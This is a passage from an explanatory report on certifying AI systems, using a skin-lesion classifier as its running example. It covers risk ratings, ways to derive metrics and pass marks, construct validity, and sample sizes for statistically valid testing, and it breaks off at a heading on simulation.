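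The same calculation is less useful for the clinic, where a medical assessor has better reason to compare the program with current care than with an industrial shutdown system. With 95% sensitivity, the program misses 100 cancers a year, or about one every 88 hours. If the dermatologists catch 80 of those, a cancer still goes untreated about every 438 hours, while even SIL 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. But dermatologists working alone also miss cancers, and some clinics might miss more without the program.

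### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 applies a similar idea to cars. The usual limit for dangerous random hardware failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL C. Engineers estimate the rate from databases of component failures and from how the parts depend on each other. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard requires this calculation only at the higher integrity levels. Software has no such limit, and a higher ASIL instead means more demanding design and testing methods.

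A learned model can also be dangerous when nothing has broken, for example when it fails to recognise a pedestrian even though the camera and computer are working. ISO 21448 addresses these hazards, but Fraunhofer IKS's *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* notes that neither it nor ISO 26262 fully covers properties specific to AI, such as robustness. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, begins to fill this gap with a safety life cycle for AI in road vehicles.

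However, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that the current version of ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't distinguish its methods by integrity level. An AI component rated ASIL D therefore gets the same set of methods as one rated ASIL A, and the manufacturer has to work out how much more evidence the ASIL D component needs. This leaves the link between risk and evidence weaker for AI in cars than for hardware, where ISO 26262 made it strong.

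Aviation rates the human's role and the severity of failure on separate scales. Guidance published in 2024 by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has three levels of AI: systems that assist a human (Level 1), systems that work with one as a team (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). The assurance level determines how thoroughly software must be developed and checked, from A if its failure could be catastrophic down to E if its failure has no effect on safety. An AI system that only advises a pilot can therefore be at Level 1 and still need a demanding assurance level, if bad advice could cause a crash.

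### Can a learned model have a failure rate?

Limits on hardware failure rates make sense because components wear out or break at random, and manufacturers can count how often. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that this reasoning doesn't apply to software. Software faults are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause and only a design change can remove it. On this view, measuring software safety through random failures isn't technically feasible and doesn't help engineers find the design problem. Techniques that examine one part at a time can also miss failures caused by interactions between parts.

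*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) offers a way to keep using failure rates. Its example is an emergency braking system in which a learned model detects signs in images. The model is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer, but the images that reach it vary. The paper defines the model's probability of failure as the share of its answers that would be wrong in the long run on random images from its input space. Engineers can then enter this number in a fault tree, as they would for a piece of hardware. A fault tree is a diagram for calculating the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of the system's parts.

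The method depends on its assumptions, and the paper describes a worst case in which the model fails on every image in a sequence. Suppose a dermatologist photographs every lesion twice and the program misses 5% of malignant lesions each time. If the errors were independent, the program would miss only 0.25% of the cancers both times, or five of 2,000 a year. But if the same feature of the lesion causes both errors, the program would still miss 100. A second look by the same model may therefore add almost no safety, even though duplicating a hardware part often makes a system much safer.

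An average can also hide where the errors are. A program with a 5% miss rate could miss every case of one unusual type of melanoma and catch all the others. A failure rate is useful for estimating the total risk, provided the test images are a random sample from the stated application domain, but it can't replace a search for the types of lesion on which the program fails.

### Harms to rights have no common scale

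One of Poretschkin and colleagues' examples of a high rating for autonomy and control is an application that changes carers' voices to make people with dementia believe a relative is speaking. This injures nobody, but many people would consider it a serious wrong. It is hard to say whether it is worse than a needless biopsy, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

The catalogue partly avoids the problem by rating each dimension separately, with examples as reference points. For fairness, decisions on visas and school admissions are rated high risk, and recognising faces in social media photos is rated medium. An assessor can usually place a new system between such examples. The problem returns when a measure lowers the risk in one dimension but raises it in another, because "high" in fairness and "high" in reliability needn't be equally bad. The catalogue doesn't even rate financial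 damage consistently. If the worst outcome is "medium financial damage", the risk is medium for reliability but low for safety and security.

Some harms to rights include physical harm that an assessor can count. If the lesion classifier works less well on dark skin, the extra missed cancers in that group belong on the same scale as all other missed cancers. This count leaves out the wrong of unequal treatment itself, so the assessor should describe it separately in words and name the people who judged how serious it was.

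### The applicant makes the first rating

In the scheme that Forster and colleagues describe, the company seeking certification rates its own system and the certifier then verifies the rating. The FDA also expects the company to propose a rating. A company may choose too low a rating because a lower one means less work. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, a single "low" rating can remove a whole dimension from the assessment.

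The applicant can usefully rate the risk first because it knows best what the system does and where it has failed. A reviewer can then challenge the applicant's written reasons for the rating. FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating and the planned evidence with it early, since a dispute is easier to resolve then than after a company has spent a year on the wrong tests.

These replies work only if someone reviews the rating. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) explains that under the draft AI Act, products that already needed an outside assessment under other safety laws, such as medical devices, would still need one, while providers would assess most other high-risk systems themselves. The adopted Act kept this basic division. A hospital that buys scheduling or recruitment software may therefore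 be the first outsider to question the provider's rating.

A buyer can check a provider's risk rating without access to the model. A clinic could ask its own dermatologists to write harm scenarios for a lesion classifier before they see the provider's, and then compare the two lists. It should be especially wary of a rating that is low because "a doctor always checks the result", unless the provider has measured how often doctors catch the classifier's mistakes.

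## Turning a requirement into a metric and a pass mark

A high reliability rating for the lesion classifier means missed cancers matter a great deal, but the developer still has to decide how many are too many. The table shows the steps for one requirement, from a broad dimension to the evidence.

| Step | For the lesion classifier |
|---|---|
| Dimension | Reliability |
| Risk area | Ordinary photographs from inside the application domain |
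| Objective | The program rarely labels a malignant lesion benign |
| Criterion | Program and dermatologist together miss at most 20 cancers a year |
| Metric | Sensitivity |
| Pass mark | At least 95% |
| Means of compliance | A test on independent images, a written justification of the pass mark, a procedure for reviewing missed cancers |

A risk area is a part of a dimension that can go wrong in its own way. Badly blurred photographs, for example, would belong to a separate area for robustness. A criterion describes in words what counts as meeting the objective, and often contains the real decision. A patients' group that objects to the 95% may actually object to the 20 missed cancers, and it can only find this out if the developer has written down every step.

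### The certAInty scheme

Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certification company CertX have built a catalogue of such chains in their certAInty project, the Swiss scheme that Forster and colleagues describe. The team derived objectives and means of compliance from 38 documents, including EU legislation, ISO/IEC and IEEE standards and aviation guidance.

| Key aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
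|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 139 | 260 |

These counts reflect where methods exist more than what matters most, since safety has only two objectives. Reliability has almost three means of compliance per objective and human oversight barely more than one, which is consistent with Forster and colleagues' remark that oversight lacks established technical methods and metrics. Fairness and data privacy had not yet been added when they wrote, so a lesion classifier could have met all 139 objectives without anyone comparing its results across skin tones.

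Forster and colleagues print two of the objectives in full. The first is that the applicant should define metrics to evaluate the system's performance and reliability. It has three means of compliance: choose suitable metrics for each main task, define the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justify the choice of metrics. The lesion classifier's developer might choose sensitivity and specificity, expect a sensitivity of 95% on the test images, and explain why accuracy would mislead. But as printed, the objective calls for a justification only of the metrics, so a developer could justify choosing sensitivity and then set the expected value at 80% without giving a reason.

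Under the second objective, which concerns explainability, the applicant should identify and document methods that meet the specified need for explanations. One means of compliance is to document these methods in proportion to what stakeholders need. Others depend on the type of model. For a decision tree, the applicant can list the branches that led to the output, and for a linear regression, the applicant can name the attributes with the most weight. Neither works for a neural network that classifies photographs. None of the means of compliance includes a number to reach, so an assessor has to judge the documentation.

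### Grades in place of pass marks

The German electrotechnical association VDE has a similar chain that ends in a grade. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) developed it with experts from companies such as Bosch, Siemens and SAP, and described it in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. VDE still presented it on its website in 2026. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as reliability, and criteria define what fulfils it. Assessors usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use indicators, which are questions whose answers suggest whether it does. The observables are the possible answers, graded from A to G on a scale that VDE (2022) modelled on the energy labels of household appliances.

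One reliability indicator covers whether the developer ensured the quality of development. An A requires a justified approach, justified metrics, a testing strategy, and live tests that cover both the intended conditions and other foreseeable situations. Virtual tests within the intended conditions are enough for a C. The grade doesn't depend on the test results, so a lesion classifier with a sensitivity of 80% could get an A if its developer had tested and documented it thoroughly.

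Hauschke and Hildebrandt deliberately made the description independent of risk and set no minimum requirements, though a company or authority can demand a particular grade. The grades help a buyer compare how carefully two developers have worked, but a buyer of a safety-critical system also needs a pass mark for performance.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt also stress that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, because each step requires a new value judgement. The same is true of the certAInty scheme, where "reliability" doesn't entail measuring sensitivity. A clinic could reasonably prefer to measure how many months the program's errors delay treatment. The file should therefore record who made each choice and why.

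### Does the metric stand for the quality?

Any of these choices can produce a metric that measures something other than the intended quality. Social scientists call how well a measurement captures the intended quality its construct validity, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied the idea to AI. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care. Some US health programmes used the cost of care as a proxy for this need when choosing patients for extra help. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. In one model researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

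A metric also has to be statistically reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. Averaging many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, so a large test can give a precise figure for the wrong quality.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. An assessor could use them to question the lesion classifier's sensitivity as follows.

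| Aspect | Question about the measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Is the figure plausible, or is it suspiciously close to 100%? |
| Content validity | Does it cover every cancer that matters, including basal cell carcinoma? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with the result of another well-checked test? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly reflect something else, such as the camera? |
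| Predictive validity | Does it predict how many cancers doctors later find in patients the program cleared? |
| Hypothesis validity | Is it lower where dermatologists would expect, such as for very early melanomas? |
| Consequential validity | What would a developer do to raise it, and would patients benefit? |

Validity is a matter of degree, so these questions call for a reasoned argument rather than a yes or no. Some of the answers depend on how the true diagnoses were established. FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) records that the agency asked its advisers whether the true diagnosis should come from laboratory examination of tissue, a panel of dermatologists or a single dermatologist. If it comes from a single dermatologist, "sensitivity" measures how often the program agrees when that doctor diagnoses cancer.

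A metric for skin tone fails several of these tests. To check whether a classifier works equally well on light and dark skin, an assessor needs to know each patient's skin tone, which many public image collections don't record. Researchers therefore estimate it from the photograph with the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is its position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. Suppose L* is 70 and b* is 20, which gives an angle of 45°. If dimmer light lowers L* to 60 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle falls to about 27°. On a commonly used scale, 45° counts as light skin and 27° as dark, although the patient is the same.

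*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compared four published ways of estimating skin tone from this angle on 10,015 ISIC images and found large disagreements. Of the images that one method put in the darkest of six groups, another put most in the second-lightest. Replacing one version of the arctangent function with another moved about a fifth of the images to a different group. Two of the methods agreed on only eight images of dark skin, and a dermatologist thought that even these probably showed lighter skin in dark photographs.

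The choice of method also changed the fairness result. Kalb and colleagues trained a classifier and grouped the same predictions by each method's estimates of skin tone. The classifier did worse as skin got darker according to one method, but did worst on the lightest skin according to another, so a developer could have reported either result.

In *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025) tested the angle on 10,000 computer-generated images with known amounts of melanin, the main skin pigment. Depending on the method, melanin alone explained 39–50% of the variation in the angle, and lighting conditions explained a further 21–31 percentage points. They call the two better methods robust to lighting, which seems generous given how much of the variation lighting explained. It would be safer for the clinic to record skin tone separately when it takes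 the photograph.

Checks of this kind are not yet routine. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Deriving a pass mark from a risk budget

A risk budget is the amount of harm that people are prepared to accept from a system over a given period. Suppose the clinic decides, after consulting doctors and patients, that program and dermatologist together may miss at most 20 of the 2,000 malignant lesions a year. The expected number of missed cancers is:

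missed cancers = malignant lesions × program's miss rate × share of the program's misses that doctors fail to catch

If the dermatologists catch 80% of the program's misses, they miss the other 20%. The program's miss rate can then be at most 20 / (2,000 × 0.2), or 5%, so the pass mark for sensitivity is 95%.

The pass mark must be higher if doctors rely too much on the program. If the dermatologists come to trust it and catch only half of its misses, the program can miss at most 2% of cancers, so the pass mark rises to 98%. The developer therefore needs a catch rate measured with doctors who have used the program for some time, and should allow for the uncertainty in that rate.

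The formula leaves out cancers that the program flags and the dermatologist wrongly dismisses. With a catch rate of 80%, if dermatologists dismissed 0.5% of the correct flags, the program's permitted miss rate would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. If they dismissed 1%, those dismissals alone would reach the limit on missed cancers, even if the program never missed one. Improving the program would then be pointless until the clinic changed how its doctors used the output.

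The catch rate may also change when the program changes. The few cancers that a very sensitive program misses are probably hard to recognise, so doctors may do worse on them too. A developer who raises sensitivity from 95% to 98% can't assume that the dermatologists will catch the same share of the cancers the program still misses.

Specificity needs its own pass mark, based on how many false alarms the clinic can handle. If the clinic has time to deal with 9,800 false alarms a year among its 98,000 benign lesions, specificity must be at least 90%. According to Dermatology Times' *AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*, MelaFind, an early AI device for detecting melanoma, left the market because its specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies and limited its clinical use.

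With a risk budget, anyone can redo the calculation when the number of patients or the catch rate changes. The budget works better as a rate than as a fixed number, because a fixed number would force a clinic with twice as many cancers to halve its miss rate, even though each patient faced the same risk as before. Its main weakness is that no calculation can justify accepting 20 missed cancers but not 30. The people who bear the risk should have a say in that decision, not just the developer.

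### Parity with existing practice

A developer can compare the program with human experts or with the system it would replace, instead of naming an acceptable number of missed cancers. The program passes if patients do at least as well as they do now.

DermaSensor is a device that helps primary care doctors decide which lesions to investigate. One FDA requirement for the device was that doctors using it characterise lesions more accurately than doctors without it, according to Innolitics's summary of the decision. In clinical studies covered by Dermatology Times (2025), primary care doctors missed 29.8% of melanomas without the device and 20.9% with it.

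If these rates held in the clinic, doctors would miss 596 of its 2,000 malignant lesions a year without the device and 418 with it. A parity rule would approve the device, while a budget of 20 misses would reject it and leave 178 more patients with a missed cancer. This is a good reason to prefer parity where specialists are scarce and current care is poor. In a clinic staffed by dermatologists, the same device would have to beat a much better baseline.

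Requiring parity with experts makes a low pass mark look acceptable if the experts perform poorly, and the result depends on which experts take part. Dermatologists who see only photographs in a study may do worse than they would with the patient in front of them, which makes the program look better by comparison. A comparison of overall accuracy can also hide an increase in missed cancers. In the clinic, a change that raised specificity by one percentage point and lowered sensitivity by five would prevent 980 false alarms and miss 100 more cancers, yet overall accuracy would rise. The parity test should therefore compare sensitivity separately.

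Other US requirements for these devices are also specific to the product. FDA (2026) moved several types of melanoma-detection device from class III, its strictest, to class II, where "special controls" apply to a particular type of device. This gives developers a more definite target than the AI Act does.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The people responsible have to keep reducing a risk until the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

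In the clinic, one more percentage point of sensitivity means the program misses 20 fewer cases. If dermatologists would have caught 16 of those anyway, four more patients get treatment. Suppose the developer gains that point by lowering the threshold for flagging a lesion, and specificity falls by one point. The clinic then has 980 more false alarms, or 245 for each additional patient treated, and might well accept that. If gaining the next point of sensitivity lowers specificity by ten points, there are 2,450 more false alarms for each additional patient treated, and the clinic might refuse.

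ALARP keeps a developer from stopping at an easy pass mark when it could do better with little sacrifice. But it is hard to turn into a number before testing, because the developer learns only from the test how much specificity is lost for each gain in sensitivity. The developer also knows better than anyone else what improvement would require, and has an interest in overstating it. A clinic can partly solve the timing problem by deciding in advance how many false alarms it will accept for each additional patient treated, for example 500, and applying that rate to the results.

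### The state of the art

A pass mark can also come from the performance of the best comparable products. Such a mark is clearly achievable, and it rises as the technology improves. The AI Act requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account.

It can be difficult to say which product is best, though. Dermatology Times reports 96% sensitivity and 34% specificity for Nevisense, another device for detecting melanoma. For DermaSensor, it reports 86.4% sensitivity and 67.2% specificity at one setting, and 100% sensitivity with many false alarms at another. Neither device is better on both metrics, and results from different studies may partly reflect different patients. The best available product may also be too dangerous to use without human supervision, or much better than a low-risk use requires.

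For the lesion classifier, the clinic can reasonably use parity as a minimum and the risk budget as the pass mark, and look at existing products to check whether the mark is realistic. If no program can reach it, the clinic should consider giving the AI a less influential role, such as a second opinion after the dermatologist's own examination, before considering a lower mark.

### Common errors

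Developers can undo all this work by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues applied part of the certAInty scheme to a model that detects seven kinds of vehicle on construction sites. Their goal was for precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, to average more than 90% across the classes. They call this figure arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate the assessment rather than build a finished product. The model fell short, averaging about 87% on the test images. For disturbances such as snow and fog, they left the target ranges until after the tests. That is acceptable when exploring a model, but a developer who then wants to claim a pass needs new test images.

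Another error is to choose a metric because it is easy to compute. Precision doesn't count the vehicles that a model overlooks, which are probably the greater danger on a construction site. Accuracy is also tempting because it is easy to compute, and *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025), a list of properties from the European Defence Agency, gives it as the metric for "model correctness". Piorkowski and colleagues want metrics to be monotonic, so that the score improves whenever the system improves on the risk in question. Accuracy fails this test in the clinic, where it can drop even as the program catches more cancers. The TAID list has "None" under metrics for properties such as autonomy and observability, which is more useful to an assessor than a convenient number that measures something else.

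Averages can hide the most dangerous errors. In Billeter and colleagues' results, the model finds an average of 83% of vehicles across the seven classes, but only 62% of dump trucks and 59% of mobile cranes. These figures need some caution, because another metric in the same table is lower in its lenient version than in its strict one for six of the classes, which shouldn't happen.

The lesion classifier could pass in the same misleading way. Of the 5,150 malignant lesions in its data set, 628 are squamous cell carcinomas, a type of skin cancer that can spread and kill, and the rest are melanomas. On a test set with this mix, a classifier could catch every melanoma, miss 257 (41%) of the squamous cell carcinomas and still have a sensitivity of 95%. A separate pass mark for each type of cancer would expose the problem, provided the test set contained enough cases of the rarer types.

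## Showing by test that a pass mark is met

Suppose the pass mark is 95% and the lesion classifier flags 97% of the malignant lesions in a test. Whether this shows that the classifier meets the pass mark depends on how the testers chose the lesions, how many there were and whether the developer had already seen them.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) uses the term "functional trustworthiness" for the qualities of a learned model that a statistical test can establish. It has three elements: a definition of the application domain that allows random sampling, minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks, and a valid test of those requirements on independent random samples. The clinic already has the second element, because its pass marks (95% sensitivity, or 98% if doctors rely too much on the program)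 come from its risk budget. Its domain definition and test still need work.

### Defining a domain to sample from

No formula can describe every patient who might walk into a clinic. Nessler and colleagues therefore want a written procedure for obtaining one random case at a time, clear enough that independent experts would understand it in the same way. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, divide the definition into three parts. For the lesion classifier they might look like this:

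| Part | For the lesion classifier |
|---|---|
| Operating context | Adults whom a dermatologist at the clinic examines for a skin lesion |
| Technical requirements | One photograph in focus, from a named camera model, at a stated resolution |
| Sampling procedure | A computer picks patients at random from everyone examined between March and May, then one lesion per patient |

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found systems that fail at this stage. One typical mistake is to train and test a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when customers will use it all over Europe.

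A test sample also needs to contain each kind of case in the proportion found in actual use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither sample matched the German mix, so neither result is the accuracy a German customer should expect.

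A different mix of cancers can also change sensitivity. The classifier that misses 41% of squamous cell carcinomas but no melanomas has 95% sensitivity on the archive, where these carcinomas make up 12% of malignant lesions. Its sensitivity would drop to 88% in a clinic where they make up 30%.

### Keeping the test data fresh

A developer who knows the test images can build a program that does well on them and worse on others, even without meaning to. Nessler and colleagues insist that no information about the test samples may reach the training process, whether through the data or through what the engineers know. They want testers to draw the samples after training has finished. This rules out certifying with a fixed test set, even a carefully assembled one, because developers would eventually adapt their models to it. Anyone can download the ISIC images, so a high score on them is weak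 evidence that a program will do well in the clinic.

Information can also leak in a less obvious way, when images of the same patient appear in both the training and the validation data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this problem in an early version of a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had 112,120 images of 30,805 patients and split the images at random, which put some patients in both sets. The model could then use features of individual patients to predict the answer. Performance fell when the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set. A lesion classifier would have the same problem if the archive held several photographs of one mole.

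A leak can also come from how people collected the data. If all the malignant photographs came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, the program could learn to recognise the hospital's camera. Its test score would be excellent, but it would do worse at a clinic that used the same camera for every patient. Even routine preparation causes leaks, for example when a developer adjusts the brightness of all images to a common average before setting some aside for testing.

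Leaks like these inflate the score, and nobody can tell from the score by how much. Adding test images from the same source makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the inflation. This justifies voiding the result after any leak, although some leaks probably do little harm.

### The smallest useful test

Suppose the program misses none of the malignant lesions in a random sample. If its true miss rate is *p*, it catches any one lesion with probability 1 − *p*, and it catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as long as the lesions are independent. To reject a miss rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the tester needs a sample so large that a program with that miss rate would get through with a probability of at most 5%:

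(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a miss rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the test needs 59 malignant lesions. For 2%, it needs 149. The approximation 3/*p* gives 60 and 150. At 99% confidence, the numbers rise to 90 and 228.

A clean result on 59 lesions doesn't make it 95% likely that the program is good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely this seemed before the test.

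A test that allows no misses also rejects many good programs. A program that misses 2% of cancers, well within the 5% limit, has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row.

### Allowing for some misses

In a larger test, the program can miss a few lesions and still pass. The tester calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. If the program misses 15 of 500 malignant lesions, its observed miss rate is 3% and the upper bound is about 4.6%, so it passes if the limit is 5%. It fails if the limit is 2%, which allows at most four misses in 500.

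With a limit of 5%, a program can miss up to 16 of the 500 lesions and still pass. The table compares its chances of passing this test and the smaller one.

| True miss rate | 59 lesions, no misses allowed | 500 lesions, up to 16 misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 30% | 97% |
| 3% | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 5% | 3% |

Both tests protect patients about equally well from a program with a 5% miss rate. The larger test is much less likely to fail a good program, so a developer confident in its program has a reason to pay for it.

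Schweighofer and colleagues give a similar example for accuracy, with a required minimum of 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 cases right hasn't shown that it exceeds the minimum, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well about 12% of the time. With 188 correct out of 200, also 94%, that chance drops to about 3% and the system passes. They list test sets too small for a confident conclusion among the mistakes from their audits.

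Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning the size of a test. Suppose the developer expects the program's miss rate to be half the limit. If the program is to have an 80% chance of passing, and a program at the limit only a 5% chance, the test needs about 380 malignant lesions for a limit of 5% and about 990 for a limit of 2%.

### Finding enough cancers

At the clinic, 2% of lesions are malignant, so a random sample needs about 25,000 lesions to include 500 malignant ones. The clinic takes three months to see that many. Someone also has to establish the true diagnosis of all 25,000, including those the program didn't flag. If doctors took tissue samples only from flagged lesions, the cancers the program missed would be counted as benign and its sensitivity would look close to perfect.

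Even a sample this large contains few cases of a rare cancer. If the sample has the same mix of cancers as the archive, about 61 of the 500 malignant lesions would be squamous cell carcinomas. That is just enough to show that the program misses fewer than 5% of them, provided it misses none of the 61. If it misses one, the test needs at least 93 squamous cell carcinomas to show the same thing.

Stratified sampling reduces the work. The tester divides the domain into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Here the tester could draw 500 lesions at random from those that the clinic has confirmed as malignant and 500 from the benign ones, then estimate sensitivity and specificity from 1,000 lesions instead of 25,000. The design works only if each stratum is complete and the selection within it is random. But cancers that no doctor recognised won't be in the records as malignant,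 and these may be the hardest cases for the program too.

For an overall figure such as accuracy, the tester also needs to know how common each stratum is. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that inspects metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy would mean that it judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly. A buyer can't interpret the 80% without knowing which kind of sample the testers used.

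Wiesbrock extends the idea to domains with many interacting conditions, such as the tracks, signals and weather that an automatic train encounters. Experts state how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm uses this to calculate the probability of every combination. Testers can use these probabilities to draw new test cases or reweight the results of old ones. Reweighting can't make up for combinations the old tests left out, and all the results depend on the frequencies the experts gave. Ideally, the system should also be equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class, which Wiesbrock admits is hardly possible to ensure systematically.

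The sample size formulas also assume that cases are independent. Ten lesions on one patient share the same skin and lighting, so they contain less information than ten lesions on ten patients. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. For the clinic, sampling one lesion per patient is simpler.

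### Several marks and several attempts

Any test at 95% confidence can pass a bad program by luck, and the risk grows with the number of tests. A program whose miss rate is right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass by the number of tests. With ten tests, each is allowed only 0.5%, and the smallest number of lesions a program must find without a miss to show a miss rate below 5% rises from 59 to 104.

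Schweighofer and colleagues want a correction whenever testers check several requirements on the same data. That is right if the certificate lists each requirement as a separate claim. But if the program must reach every pass mark to be accepted, the correction is stricter than necessary. Even without it, a program that falls short on sensitivity has at most a 5% chance of passing the sensitivity test, and so of being accepted. Repeated attempts are the greater danger, and an assessor should ask how many tests the developer ran before the reported one.

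### Failures too rare to test for

A clinic can collect a few hundred cancer cases, but the same calculation gives an infeasible amount of testing for the strictest safety targets. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

Such targets can still make sense. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement for each of them isn't excessive.

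In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers at NASA would have to wait to see a system fail once if its probability of failure were 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would be far too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

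Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini looked at a command and control system whose developers fixed the software after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Common faults show up early, while rare ones take longer to find and fixing each one improves the software less.

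Butler and Finelli found that testing can be practical for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. In their most favourable example, the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, so testing would take 16 days. The lesion classifier is also fast, but the hard part of testing it is establishing the true diagnosis.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits a widely cited calculation of how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, or safer. The calculation is by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with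 95% confidence that it does no worse. Showing that it does 20% better would take about five billion miles, allowing for the fatalities that are likely along the way.

By 2020, the driverless car company Waymo had covered more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, about 7% of the 275 million, and fleets have grown since. The 275 million miles must also be free of fatalities, and the calculation assumes that the cars and driving conditions stay the same throughout. Companies update their software frequently, so they need a further argument for counting miles driven by an older version.

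### What prior knowledge can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the test, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. But an ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify so much detail, and when failures are rare, the details they can't justify can determine the answer.

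Zhao and colleagues ask for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Many complete distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one is least favourable to the system. If *n* tests produce no failures, the confidence that the failure rate is below the limit *p* is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

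In this case, the system either just reaches the target or is just bad enough to exceed the limit. The 275 million miles fall to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that driverless cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and rise to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

The formula gives similar contrasts for the lesion classifier. An assessor who is 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1% needs only 19 malignant lesions without a miss to be 95% confident that it is below 5%. One who is 10% confident needs 125, more than twice as many as in the ordinary test. The saving comes from the prior confidence, so the assessor has to be able to defend it. In a car, that confidence might rest on a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A neural network that sorts photographs has nothing comparable, so a low prior confidence is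 easier to justify.

The method can also show when experience with an old version is of little use. Suppose a car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality and its maker releases an update. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met the target but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

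### What simulation can add

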